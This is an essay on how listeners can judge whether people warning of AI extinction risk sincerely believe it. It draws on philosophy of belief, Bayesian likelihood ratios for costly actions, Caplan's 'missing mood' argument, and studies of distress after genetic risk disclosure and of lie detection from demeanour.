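# Judging what speakers really believe about AI risk from their emotions and their costly actions

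## What it means to infer a belief from conduct

Inferring a belief from conduct means judging what people think is true from their actions and the emotions they show, as well as from what they say. This became a public question about artificial intelligence in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Many readers doubted his sincerity. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, reported the suspicion that the post, which came weeks before the company's expected stock-market listing, was "fear marketing".

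Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent catastrophe of similar scale. People who worry about AI think it could cause such a catastrophe if people used it to design biological weapons, or if systems more capable than their makers escaped human control. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade, which is an ordinary figure among people who worry about AI. Axios lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20% and Elon Musk at up to 20%. But anyone can state a number without believing it, so a listener who wants to know whether the speaker means it has to look for something harder to fake. The two candidates are the emotion the speaker shows and what the speaker does with money, time and career.

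### Belief, credence and sincerity

Believing something seems to involve more than being ready to say it. In a 1949 example that Eric Schwitzgebel quotes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle describes a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. That person will say so, contradict anyone who denies it and draw conclusions from it, but will also skate warily, shudder, imagine disasters and warn the other skaters. On this account, a belief is a bundle of dispositions to speak, act and feel in certain ways. Marley-Payne's *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes the main opposing view, intellectualism, which ties belief to speech and conscious judgement. On that view, people whose conduct conflicts with their words still believe what they say. An intellectualist can use conduct as evidence that somebody is lying, but will not treat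 it as part of the belief.

Credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hubinger reported a credence of more than 0.1 in human extinction within ten years, which may leave nearly 0.9 for survival. It isn't odd for someone with a credence of 0.1 to keep saving for retirement, though it would be at 0.99. But 0.1 is far above the risk people accept elsewhere. Axios compares it with hearing from Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Axios also reports that inside a laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, it is hardly a credence, and conduct that doesn't match it is weak evidence of bad faith.

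Sincerity means that a speaker believes what he or she asserts. It does not depend on whether the assertion is true.

A speaker who warns of extinction may then be in one of four situations. She may believe the warning and act on it, like the wary skater. She may believe it and carry on as before. She may profess it without believing it, whether as a deliberate lie or as something less deliberate. Or she may have talked herself into it because the belief was convenient, in which case she now holds it sincerely and will behave much as any other believer does. (Even this is disputed. Porcher, in *Against the Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, argues that the behaviour of self-deceived people is so conflicted that neither the convenient belief nor its opposite describes them accurately.)

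The hardest believer to judge is the one who carries on as before, because from outside she looks just like someone who never believed. Sometimes she has what Schwitzgebel calls an excusing condition. The skater who fails to warn the others may have the sun in his eyes, or may want to see them fall in, and neither counts against his believing that the ice is thin. People who fear AI and still build it can claim an excuse too. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, described his former colleagues as convinced that nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk". If they think that, they are acting on their belief by staying. Some excuses must be rejected, though, or any behaviour would be compatible with any belief. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse once accepting it would make the generalisation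 useless. By that rule, an excuse that an AI company could use equally well whether it raced or paused should carry little weight.

### How words and belief come apart

Schwitzgebel is more interested in people who have no excuse and no intention to deceive. Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism, sincerely judges that death is not bad and can recite arguments for this that he finds compelling. Yet he trembles on the battlefield, regrets the death of good people and takes steps to put off his own. Ben reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but he drives to it on each of the next two mornings. According to Schwitzgebel, Kaipeng is in between believing and not believing that death is not bad, much as a man of five foot eleven is in between tall and not tall. An accurate description has to list which of the relevant dispositions he has and which he lacks.

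Other philosophers give more definite answers. David Hunter, whom Schwitzgebel discusses, holds that such people believe what their conduct indicates and are merely alienated from the belief. *Dissonance and Irrationality* (2014) defends the view that they hold two contradictory beliefs, arguing that the in-between account misses their inner conflict. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, explains such cases using only credences that are highly sensitive to context. Kaipeng's confidence that death is not bad is high in his study and falls when death comes near. Schwitzgebel objects that this leaves nothing to say about a person's general attitude, for instance while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about the subject. The objection seems fair, but Rowbottom's account is the easiest to apply to AI. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 20% during a seminar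 on the subject and act on a figure nearer 1% when choosing a mortgage, without lying either time.

Which description is useful depends on who is asking. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Juliet, is a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but keeps underrating her black students. Someone picking debate teams can count on her as an egalitarian, but a black student choosing courses can't. An executive who warns about AI may be split in the same way. A journalist who wants to know which side he will take in an argument can then go by his words, while a regulator who wants to know what he will do when caution costs money should look at the rest of his behaviour. Schwitzgebel later generalised this in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, arguing that philosophers should count people as fully believing something only if they generally act and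 react accordingly, because those overall patterns are what matter most.

Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, uses a narrower notion of belief. Her first example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors believe that it will hold, or they would not step onto it, yet they feel vertigo. A newspaper reporter watched one woman clutch the glass wall with one hand and a guard's arm with the other. Gendler calls this fearful state alief, an automatic cluster of image, feeling and impulse that a person's surroundings set off. Its content here is roughly "Not a safe place to be! Get off!" She argues that the nervous visitor is not trying to fool anybody, and is not deceiving herself, since she readily says that the glass is safe. She is not hedging against a small chance of collapse, and she has not forgotten that the floor is solid, or she would do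 something more drastic than hesitate.

In that example fear accompanies a belief in safety. It should also be possible to believe firmly in a danger and feel little fear, because reading a probability in a report does not cause the alarm that a drop under one's feet does. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases without alief. Schwitzgebel objects that Gendler makes automatic reactions too stupid and considered opinions too rational. Habits do respond to evidence, since somebody who starts using a new car park soon walks towards it without thinking. Many people's considered opinions hardly respond to evidence at all.

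This dispute affects what emotions and actions can show about belief. If Gendler is right, a considered choice such as a bet reveals belief but trembling reveals something else, so a person who predicts catastrophe doesn't need to explain being calm. If Schwitzgebel is right, fear is part of believing that something is dangerous, so a speaker who never feels it, and has nothing to excuse its absence, believes in the danger somewhat less than fully. Neither view gives grounds for accusing the calm speaker of lying.

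Some people profess a claim but lack the expectations that ought to go with it. Daniel Dennett calls this "belief in belief". When something is hard to believe, it is often much easier to believe that one ought to believe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, explains the idea in *Belief in Belief* with a story of Carl Sagan's. A man says he has a dragon in his garage. When his neighbours ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it makes no sound. When they suggest throwing flour into the air to show its outline, he says flour passes straight through it. Yudkowsky argues that the man must have an accurate picture of an empty garage somewhere in his mind, because he knows in advance which results he will have to excuse.

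The man need not be lying. Yudkowsky thinks Dennett oversimplifies here, because the man need never think that believing in dragons is good. He only has to flinch from admitting, even to himself, that there is no dragon. Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Professing and Cheering*, describes a woman on a conference panel who recounted at great length, and with what looked to him like pride, how a primordial cow licked a god into existence, though she clearly knew enough science to know better. In practice, this suggests asking what a speaker anticipates. Someone who expects AI systems to slip out of control should be ready to say what he would expect to see along the way, and to become somewhat less confident if it fails to appear. Having excuses prepared in case it doesn't appear would be a bad sign.

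Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, develops a similar idea into criteria for distinguishing factual belief from religious "credence", by which he means an attitude nearer to imagining than to ordinary belief, rather than a probability. A factual belief guides action in every setting, underlies a person's inferences even when that person is imagining things, and tends to give way to contrary evidence. For example, children playing with a Play-Doh cookie still know that they should not really bite it, so the factual belief guides them even during the game (WGBH 2014, summarizing his argument). Religious credence generally lacks those features. People feel that they ought to hold it, elaborate on it freely, take it from special authorities, and may drop it when an authority is disgraced. Van Leeuwen cites fieldwork among the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their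 ancestors as real and powerful when building a tomb or interpreting a dream, but describe death as total annihilation in other contexts. He also cites a study of people leaving cults, in which a conflict of values, such as concluding that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the last stage of doubt in 71% of cases.

Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, disputes the contrast. He surveys evidence that beliefs about ordinary matters of fact also fade outside the settings that bring them to mind, and that supernatural beliefs often do guide behaviour. Van Leeuwen has defended the distinction in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, but a review of his later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds no systematic evidence on how many religious people hold their doctrines in the make-believe way and how many simply believe them. The criteria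 are still useful for judging belief in any claim that a group prizes, including claims about extinction by AI. There is more reason to think a speaker believes such a claim if it guides her choices when nobody who admires it is watching, and if results from new models change her estimate. Given Levy's evidence, though, a failure to act on the claim outside the seminar room seems to be weak evidence of make-believe.

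### Bayes' rule and the rare sacrifice

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, remarks that attributing beliefs can seem "a dark, risky, and imponderable business", especially when the beliefs are exotic. Probability theory at least makes some of the risk explicit. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change an opinion, and in its odds form it is a single multiplication:

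odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the speaker believes the claim, divided by its probability if the speaker does not. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 50% probability equals odds of 1.

Take a listener who has no idea whether a speaker believes her own warning and so starts at 50%. The speaker then makes some large sacrifice that fits the warning. Suppose that 5% of believers in her position would do this and 0.5% of non-believers would (both figures are invented). Then:

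likelihood ratio = 0.05 / 0.005 = 10

odds after the sacrifice = 1 × 10 = 10

probability of belief = 10 / 11 ≈ 91%

Now suppose that she makes no sacrifice. Of believers 95% would also have made none, and of non-believers 99.5%:

likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.995 ≈ 0.955

probability of belief = 0.955 / 1.955 ≈ 49%

A headcount gives the same result. Among 1,000 believers and 1,000 non-believers, 50 believers and 5 non-believers make the sacrifice. Since 50 of the 55 people who make it are believers, making it is strong evidence of belief. The people who do not make it include 950 believers and 995 non-believers, so failing to make it is almost no evidence of disbelief. People often complain that a speaker cannot really believe in the danger because she would otherwise have resigned or given her money away. This assumes that most believers would do such things. If only one in twenty would,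 her failure to do so lowers the probability that she believes by only about one percentage point, from 50% to 49%.

The absence of an action is stronger evidence when nearly every believer would take that action. If 90% of believers and 45% of non-believers would do some easy and obvious thing, doing it raises the probability that a speaker believes from 50% to only 67%, while failing to do it lowers the probability to about 15%. Many absences that are each weak evidence can also add up to stronger evidence. If a speaker passes up ten opportunities for a sacrifice like the one above, the probability falls to about 39% if the ten are independent, but they seldom are, since one mortgage or one sick parent can explain all ten.

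The weak point of the calculation is the assumption that only 0.5% of non-believers would leave a company in protest. If leaving also brings fame and a book contract, non-believers have their own reasons to do it, and raising their share to 2.5% cuts the likelihood ratio from 10 to 2 and the final figure from 91% to 67%. The result also depends on the starting point. A sceptic who begins at 10% and accepts a ratio of 10 ends at about 53%, barely above even odds. Finally, the calculation only separates believers from non-believers, so it counts a speaker who has talked herself into the belief as a believer. That is correct as far as sincerity goes, because she does believe it, but no sacrifice on her part can show how she came to believe it.

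### What a finding of sincerity is good for

Listeners who conclude that a speaker means what she says can better predict what she will do, for example whether she would accept a costly pause. They also learn what to blame her for. An executive who spreads a fear she does not share is a fraud. If she does share it and has no good excuse for building the technology, she is, by her own estimate, gambling with other people's lives, which seems worse.

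Showing that a speaker believes a warning does not show that the warning is true. Testimony is a guide to the facts only if the speaker is competent as well as sincere. A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. If a salesman would give the warning in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his warning should not change anyone's mind. The same is true of an honest person who would have become alarmed in either case, and nearly true of someone who believes the warning because it suits her.

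Company insiders are plainly competent on some questions. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain*, points out that laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead, so their staff are often describing progress that outsiders cannot check. Learning that they are sincere tells us a lot about that progress. It tells us less about whether a superhuman system would turn on its makers, because nobody has ever worked with one. People outside the companies also take that risk seriously. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Those answers do not depend on whether company executives are sincere.

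Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate motive from fact completely in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that whether talk of danger is profitable has no effect on whether the danger is real. We can learn a little from the executives' incentives about how far to trust them, but to find out how smart machines would behave, we have to study the machines and the arguments about them.

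This is surely right as a point of logic, but it is a lot to expect of readers who cannot assess those arguments and have to rely on somebody's word. For them, a speaker's motive properly affects how much one warning should count. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely partly on testimony. In the same answer they appeal to a Nobel laureate, the most cited living scientist and "hundreds of visibly nervous researchers", which is an argument from who is worried and how worried they look.

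## The emotion a believer would be expected to show

When Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to how nervous AI researchers look, they assume that people who believe in a danger usually show it. The economist Bryan Caplan starts from the same assumption and thinks listeners should trust people less if they don't show the emotion their view calls for. He made this argument in *The Meaning of Mood*, a December 2015 post on his blog, Bet On It, and a month later he called the absence of that emotion a "missing mood".

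In this argument, a listener states the view in question, works out what a reasonable person who held it would feel, compares that with what its holders seem to feel, and trusts them less if the two differ. One of Caplan's examples, from Bet On It's *The Missing Moods*, is the hawk. Modern war almost always kills large numbers of innocent people. A hawk may be right that a particular war would prevent something worse, but a reasonable hawk would feel sorrow about these deaths and keep looking for a peaceful way out. Caplan writes that he has never known a hawk who expressed this. The hawks he knows are angry or swaggering, and when he brings up civilian deaths they talk about the enemy's collective guilt, or sometimes laugh. He therefore puts little weight on what hawks say.

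He doesn't claim this proves them wrong. He also applies the test to his own side, complaining that he has often heard fellow libertarians sneer at the poor in private. In the December post, which first appeared on the economics site Econlib, he calls the method a "fallible heuristic" for people who lack the time or expertise to check a claim directly. He ends by asking readers what psychological research there is on mood and accuracy, which suggests he wasn't relying on any.

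Caplan suspects that hawks haven't considered the harm the war would do, which would make them poor judges of whether to fight it. He doesn't doubt that they want the war. Using a missing mood to show that somebody is insincere requires a further inference, from "she hasn't thought this through" to "she doesn't believe it". People who apply the argument to AI usually make that inference, but it is risky because thoughtlessness explains a missing mood at least as well as disbelief does.

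### Trusting the calm

Earlier in 2015 Caplan had recommended what looks like the opposite rule. Under his "mellow heuristic", also published on Bet On It, a listener who has little direct information about a dispute assumes that the less emotional side is right. Caplan argues that strong emotion gets in the way of clear thinking. He adds that people who want to persuade normally lead with their best evidence, so those who spend most of their time emoting probably have nothing better. He admits that the rule would favour Hannibal Lecter, the fictional murderer, in a debate with one of his traumatised victims.

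Suppose a speaker says calmly that AI may well kill everyone. Her calm counts in her favour under the mellow heuristic but against her under the missing-mood argument, and weeping would reverse both verdicts. A listener who uses whichever rule suits him can dismiss her either way, so he learns nothing from her mood. If tears would make him think her less reliable, the absence of tears has to make him think her at least slightly more reliable.

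Both rules can hold if some mood between flippancy and hysteria satisfies them. Caplan seems to have this in mind. He says that we believe a person who discusses alleged war crimes sombrely over one who is flippant about them, and the speech he writes for his reasonable hawk is sorrowful but entirely composed. A grave and steady manner would pass both tests for a danger some years away, but no manner would for an immediate danger, because the proper mood is then alarm, which counts against a speaker under the mellow heuristic. One reader of Econlib remarked that he would take a warning that his house was on fire less seriously if it were given calmly. Speakers who think that AI could kill everyone within ten years are somewhere between these cases, so listeners can reasonably disagree about which mood to expect from them.

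When the argument is about sincerity, the rules also apply to different questions. A speaker's tears may be evidence that she believes her warning, but also that she reasoned poorly in reaching it.

People can be calm for reasons other than clear thinking or disbelief. Readers who replied to the mellow heuristic on Econlib pointed out that a professional speaker will nearly always be calmer than a crowd of students, and that the side with power tends to be calmer. Another reader, replying on Bet On It, added that people who represent an institution are often calm because the consequences fall on somebody else. The head of an AI company is a practised speaker with a good deal of power, so he would be expected to appear calm whatever he believes.

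### Muehlhauser's researchers and Musk

The best-known use of the missing mood in the debate about AI is a short post, *Musk's non-missing mood* (2021), by Luke Muehlhauser, who was then making grants on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser writes that over the years he and his colleagues had spoken to many machine-learning researchers who claimed to see a moderate chance (5%, 15% or even 40%) that AI systems would destroy human civilisation within a few decades. Many of them did not seem especially upset, worried or sad about it, or seem to be doing anything in particular as a result. He adds that such estimates were not rare among people who published at the leading AI conferences. According to Axios, they are still routine among leading researchers.

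Muehlhauser contrasts these researchers with Elon Musk. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked Musk about his warnings, Musk stared at the table and took a deep breath. Muehlhauser thought he looked sad, dejected and fatalistic. Musk said he had tried for years to persuade people to slow AI down and regulate it, but nobody had listened. He said he had met President Obama only for this purpose, and had spoken to Congress and to a meeting of all 50 state governors. He argued that regulation normally comes years after a technology first does damage, which would be too late for AI.

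The rest of the case concerns what Musk did. Muehlhauser believes his statement that he founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, ultimately to avert an AI catastrophe, on the principle "If you can't beat it, join it." Muehlhauser himself doubts that implants can do this. But he concludes that Musk feels the danger "in his bones" and is spending a significant fraction of his time and capital on it. (He wrote this two years before Musk founded an AI company of his own.)

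Muehlhauser's test is much harsher than Caplan's, because it uses mood to separate people who believe in the danger from people who only profess to. It also tests mood and action together. The researchers lacked both and Musk had both, so we can't tell from the comparison how much either would count for alone. Muehlhauser didn't compare the researchers with colleagues who thought the danger negligible, who might have been just as cheerful.

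His account does say that some of the researchers stated their figure "perhaps after some discussion and argument", which helps his case. Someone who has just lost an argument may concede 15% without the number changing what they expect to happen, and they would look just like the researchers he saw. Musk's dejection is not quite clear evidence either, because most of what he said to Rogan was about being ignored, which is upsetting in itself. Still, a man who is bitter that nobody heeded his warning probably meant it.

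### Why a believer might seem untroubled

The second step of Caplan's argument, working out in advance what mood a believer should show, is harder than he makes it look. He borrows an example from Alex Epstein, a defender of fossil fuels, who says that anyone who thought the fuels were dangerous should feel sorrow, gratitude for what the fuels have done, resignation at giving them up, and determination to find substitutes. A reader on Econlib doubted that 100 people picked at random would agree on any such list.

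There is some evidence that people overestimate the emotion that learning of a risk would cause. *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk* surveyed healthy adults, who expected to feel worry and sadness when they imagined learning that their genes put them at high risk of Alzheimer's disease. They also expected some worry and sadness when they imagined a low-risk result. Studies of people who actually receive such results find no significant depression or anxiety in the short term. The survey paper acknowledges that participants may have overestimated their reactions.

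#### Fear that fades

A reader called Robert suggested in a comment on Muehlhauser's post that everyone has a nearly constant level of anxiety, which even a death sentence raises for only a few weeks or months. If that is right, a researcher who became convinced of the danger in 2015 may have finished grieving before anyone looked for signs of it.

Genetic testing is a good test of this because researchers know when each person learned of the danger. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer's disease biomarkers to research participants* (Bemelmans, Tromp and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 14 studies, nearly all of which concerned a gene variant called APOE ε4. The variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's without making it certain, and at the time no treatment could prevent the disease. In one of the studies, 76 people said how they felt after learning their result.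 Of the 27 carriers, 8 felt depressed about it at one month, 5 at four months and 4 at ten months, while none of the non-carriers did at any point.

The largest group of studies in the review comes from a series of randomised trials called REVEAL. The first had 162 participants, all close relatives of Alzheimer's patients. Everyone received an estimate of their risk, and the researchers chose at random who would also learn their genotype. After six weeks, carriers who knew their genotype averaged 5.2 on a 63-point anxiety scale, against 4.4 for people who had not learned theirs. After a year the figures were 4.4 and 4.2. Depression scores were just as close. Carriers reported more distress about the test itself, 9.4 against 5.2 for non-carriers on a 75-point scale at six weeks. Among the carriers, 16.7% changed their long-term care insurance, compared with 4.35% of those who had not learned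 their genotype. The groups were small, but people can apparently take a danger seriously enough to insure against it while scoring about the same as others on general measures of anxiety and depression.

Interviews with participants help explain this. Of 17 carriers, 6 had become more worried and 4 were relieved because they had expected worse. The other 7 were neither, and said that the test could not predict much and only confirmed a risk they had already accepted. A researcher who has lived with the idea of AI catastrophe for years might well say the same after reading a new forecast.

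These trials can't show how believers in general feel. *Disclosure of Genetic Risk Factors for Alzheimer’s Disease to Cognitively Healthy Individuals* notes that the studies excluded people with clinically significant anxiety or depression, recruited mainly women and well-educated people, and followed participants for only about a year.

Results for other diseases are mixed. *Hopefulness predicts resilience after hereditary colorectal cancer genetic testing* cites a study of hereditary cancers in which distress had risen in 29.3% of participants two weeks after their result and in 14.1% after six months. After testing for the breast-cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, according to *Predictive genetic testing for BRCA1/2 in a UK clinical cohort*, distress returned to its earlier level within a year among British patients but stayed high among carriers in a smaller Australian group. *Do Attachment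 Style and Emotion Regulation Strategies Indicate Distress in Predictive Testing?* found that carriers of Huntington's disease and two other inherited brain diseases were no more distressed than non-carriers at the first follow-up but were more distressed at the second. These mixed results fit the wider research on happiness. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* quotes the psychologist Richard Lucas's conclusion that "adaptation is not inevitable", which contradicts an early theory that people always return to a set point.

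Emotion may also track probability very loosely. The review of Alzheimer's disclosure just mentioned reports that people who learned of a raised risk felt about as little distress as people who learned that they had a mutation certain to cause disease. On that evidence, we shouldn't expect a researcher who puts the risk from AI at 40% to look much sadder than one who puts it at 5%. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) even found that a year after testing, people with an increased risk were less depressed than people whose estimated risk had not changed, perhaps because bad news is easier to live with than continued doubt.

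Adaptation is a good excuse for a missing mood, but it implies earlier distress and doesn't cover everyone. Someone who became convinced ten years ago should be able to describe a bad few months at the start, and someone convinced last week should be going through them now. Some of the researchers Muehlhauser met had apparently arrived at their figure during the conversation, so they had had no time to get used to it.

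#### Temperament

Robert's theory also covers differences between people. He thought that most people normally feel very little anxiety, but that Musk belonged to an unusually dissatisfied and stressed minority. If he is right, Musk's dejection partly reflects his temperament. Observers can allow for temperament by comparing how a speaker reacts to AI risk with how he reacts to other things. If someone is placid about everything, his calm about extinction is not evidence of what he believes. It is odder for someone who loses sleep over a conference deadline to be relaxed about a 15% chance that everyone he knows will be killed. But this comparison requires knowing the speaker fairly well, and most people judging an executive from a video don't.

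#### Nothing to be done

Another reader thought that the researchers' calm was a defence. In this view, they are upset when they first become convinced of the risk, but they find nothing useful to do, so they move on and protect themselves from the thought. Robert described doing this. He has young children and thinks it very likely that AI will end their lives. He harangued everyone he knew for a while, his wife grew angry at his gloom, and he concluded that he could not influence anything. He wrote that he was now "relaxing into hedonistic fatalism". It's hard to doubt from his comment that he believes it, but anybody who met him at a party would have noticed nothing.

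Someone answered that this excuse is much weaker for AI researchers, who can stop, move to safety work, or at least tell the public what they think. That seems right, and it matters because Muehlhauser was describing AI researchers. But the reply isn't decisive, since people often carry on with work they enjoy and are good at even when they suspect they shouldn't. Learning of a risk also changes behaviour less than one might hope. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* pooled three studies, with 239 participants, and found no evidence that learning their genetic risk of cancer or heart disease led people to drink less alcohol.

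#### Grimness gets in the way

Nate Soares (So8res online) objects to the idea that people ought to feel as bad as the world is. His essay "Detach the grim-o-meter", written in about 2015, imagines that everyone has an internal gauge of grimness with at most twelve settings. A film detective looking for a kidnapped child can let the gauge rise as the child's danger grows. But Soares thinks the gauge can't sensibly be tied to the state of a world with billions of people whose whole future is at stake, because it would either stay at the maximum or swing with every item of foreign news. In his view, it should respond to the work in front of you, rising when that work gets hard and falling when there is a chance to rest. He recommends resolve mixed with playfulness, curiosity and some dark humour, and sees nothing wrong with facing the bad things in the world and then going on a picnic.

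A reader of Muehlhauser's post used this essay to argue against him. In that reader's experience, people who are constantly weighed down do no creative research and burn out more often. He also didn't want "freaking out" to become something every safety researcher feels obliged to signal. This worry is serious because once a community treats visible distress as proof of sincerity, its members have a reason to display it, and the display stops being informative.

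Some people deliberately manage their mood. *(Somewhat) More Optimistic* (Smith, 2026) describes how Richard Smith became severely depressed while writing a book on AI and human extinction. Before Christmas he vowed to lighten up for the sake of his friends and family, but he had relapses. At his brother's sixtieth birthday, he ranted about the end of days at a couple he didn't know until they left for the buffet. For much of that winter, a stranger might have met him in either mood, and he was working on the book throughout.

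Soares recommends cheerfulness as a way to get more done, so a speaker who cites his advice to explain their calm should be hard at work on the problem. His essay is compatible with his and Yudkowsky's later appeal to nervous researchers, because one can treat nervousness as a sign of belief without treating its absence as a sign of disbelief.

#### Different values

The remaining objection is that a listener may mistake a difference in values for insincerity. Caplan's hawk feels little sorrow over foreign civilians, perhaps because he cares little about them, but he could still sincerely believe that the war is necessary. Readers on Econlib easily turned the method against Caplan. One suggested that a reasonable anti-communist should be in anguish at having to give up on perfect equality. Another said that a supporter of open borders should be nervous about the collapse of Western civilisation,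 and that Caplan obviously isn't, because he doesn't think the risk is serious.

For AI the objection needs changing, since the people who state the risk would die too. Kaelthas, a reader of Muehlhauser's post, tried to adapt it. He argued that a person's chance of getting cancer in the next few decades is at least as high as the chance of extinction by AI, that cancer is a far nastier way to die, and that most people who profess to care about the fate of mankind are lying. A researcher who thinks this way could put the risk at 15% and feel about it much as he feels about his own mortality, which most people bear cheerfully enough. His estimate would be sincere, but his calm would suggest that he doesn't care much about the fate of mankind.

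A survey of AI researchers gives this some support. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and it was not among the ten most common concerns. Yet in the 2024 survey that Alexander cites, many AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but it seems that many researchers will state a substantial probability when asked for one and think about other things the rest of the time. They may hold the belief in the patchy way that Schwitzgebel describes, or they may care more about existing problems.

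One reader wrote that the people most worried about an AI catastrophe ought to show a glimmer of eager curiosity when somebody proposes a new way to make AI safe, since the problem might turn out to be solvable. He had almost never seen this. He usually met uneasy defensiveness instead, and he suspected that part of their self-image depended on the problem being very hard. If he is right, that is a reason to doubt their judgement of new ideas, but not a reason to doubt that they are afraid.

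### How much a mood is worth

The small Alzheimer's study allows a rough calculation, if carriers stand in for believers and non-carriers for non-believers. At one month 19 of the 27 carriers did not feel depressed, against all 49 of the non-carriers:

likelihood ratio of the missing mood = (19/27) / (49/49) ≈ 0.70

A listener who started at 50% would drop to about 41%. At ten months, when 23 of 27 carriers did not feel depressed, the ratio is 0.85, so the listener would drop only to 46%.

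The present mood is stronger evidence. No non-carrier reported it, so an exact ratio can't be calculated, but with a sample of this size the true share among non-carriers could be as high as about 6%. Even at 6%, the ratio would be nearly 5 at one month and a little over 2 at ten months, which would move a listener from 50% to about 83% and 70%, respectively.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The participants were asked directly about their feelings, whereas a listener has to infer a speaker's feelings from her face or voice. The non-carriers had also just received good news, while people who don't believe in AI catastrophe may have reasons to look worried about it. And in the REVEAL trial the carriers' distress was about the test and hardly affected their general mood, so a speaker's good mood at dinner is almost no evidence of what she believes. A missing mood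 counts as evidence, if at all, only while she is talking about the danger.

For the head of an AI company speaking on stage, a missing mood might have a likelihood ratio of 0.95, because composure is part of the job. Visible anguish might have a ratio between 1 and 1.5, since it can be useful to him. For a researcher who has held the view for years, a missing mood is perhaps 0.9. Emotion is most informative when the speaker became convinced recently, is talking in private with nothing to gain, and is known to fret about smaller things. A missing mood might then have a ratio of 0.5, which would lower a listener's confidence that the speaker believes the claim from 50% to 33%, and real distress might have a ratio of 5. These are guesses, but only very unusual assumptions would justify a confident charge of insincerity from a missing mood alone.

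The researchers Muehlhauser describes are fairly close to the case in which emotion is informative. He spoke to them directly, some had only just arrived at their estimate, and they could do something about the risk. A likelihood ratio of about 0.7 seems fair for any one of them. Observing the same reaction in many of them adds less evidence than it appears to, because if he expected too much emotion from believers, he made that mistake every time. Musk's dejection, which he showed in one interview in front of a large audience, might justify a ratio of 2.

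## How well observers can read sincerity from face, voice and words

Muehlhauser read Musk's mood partly from a stare and a deep breath, and most people who judge the head of an AI company have only video to go on. American courts also rely on people's ability to judge sincerity from demeanor. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) quotes jury instructions to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". The courts exclude polygraphs and experts on deception, on the theory that jurors are good at spotting lies by themselves. Psychologists have tested that theory for decades and found little support for it.

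### Strangers judging strangers

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) describes the usual experiment. Researchers ask people, typically college students, either to tell the truth or to lie, for instance about their opinions or something they have witnessed. Other people then watch the recordings and say who was lying. The researchers know who lied because they gave the speakers their instructions, but nobody can check a judgment of Musk's sincerity about AI risk that way.

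Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 research documents, in which 24,483 people judged 4,435 speakers. They left out studies in which the judges already knew the speaker, had received training or could use a device such as a polygraph, so the judges were in roughly the same position as someone watching a stranger on a screen. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe people.

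The likelihood ratio shows how little such a judgement is worth. Suppose an observer is right 54% of the time about sincere speakers and also about insincere ones. If he thinks that a speaker is sincere:

likelihood ratio = 0.54 / 0.46 ≈ 1.17

probability that she is sincere, starting from 50% = 1.17 / 2.17 ≈ 54%

The judges' tendency to believe people makes no difference to this result. On average, they accepted 61.3% of truths and 52.5% of lies, a ratio that is also about 1.17. Their judgments that someone was lying were slightly more informative. They judged 47.5% of lies and 38.7% of truths to be lies, so such a judgment would lower a listener's confidence that the speaker is honest from 50% to about 45%. Finding a speaker's manner convincing should raise a cynic's confidence from 10% to 11.5% and an admirer's from 90% to 91%.

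Asking more people gives limited extra evidence because they are watching the same performance and probably share ideas about how liars behave, so they will often make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, the verdicts of ten viewers who all thought the speaker sincere would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 4.8, raising the probability of sincerity from 50% to 83%.

Bond and DePaulo think people have some ability to tell lies from truths. Truths look more honest than lies by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which is a larger effect than roughly 60% of those that social psychologists study. This is evidence that demeanour carries some information, but a viewer deciding whether to trust one executive is still right only 54% of the time.

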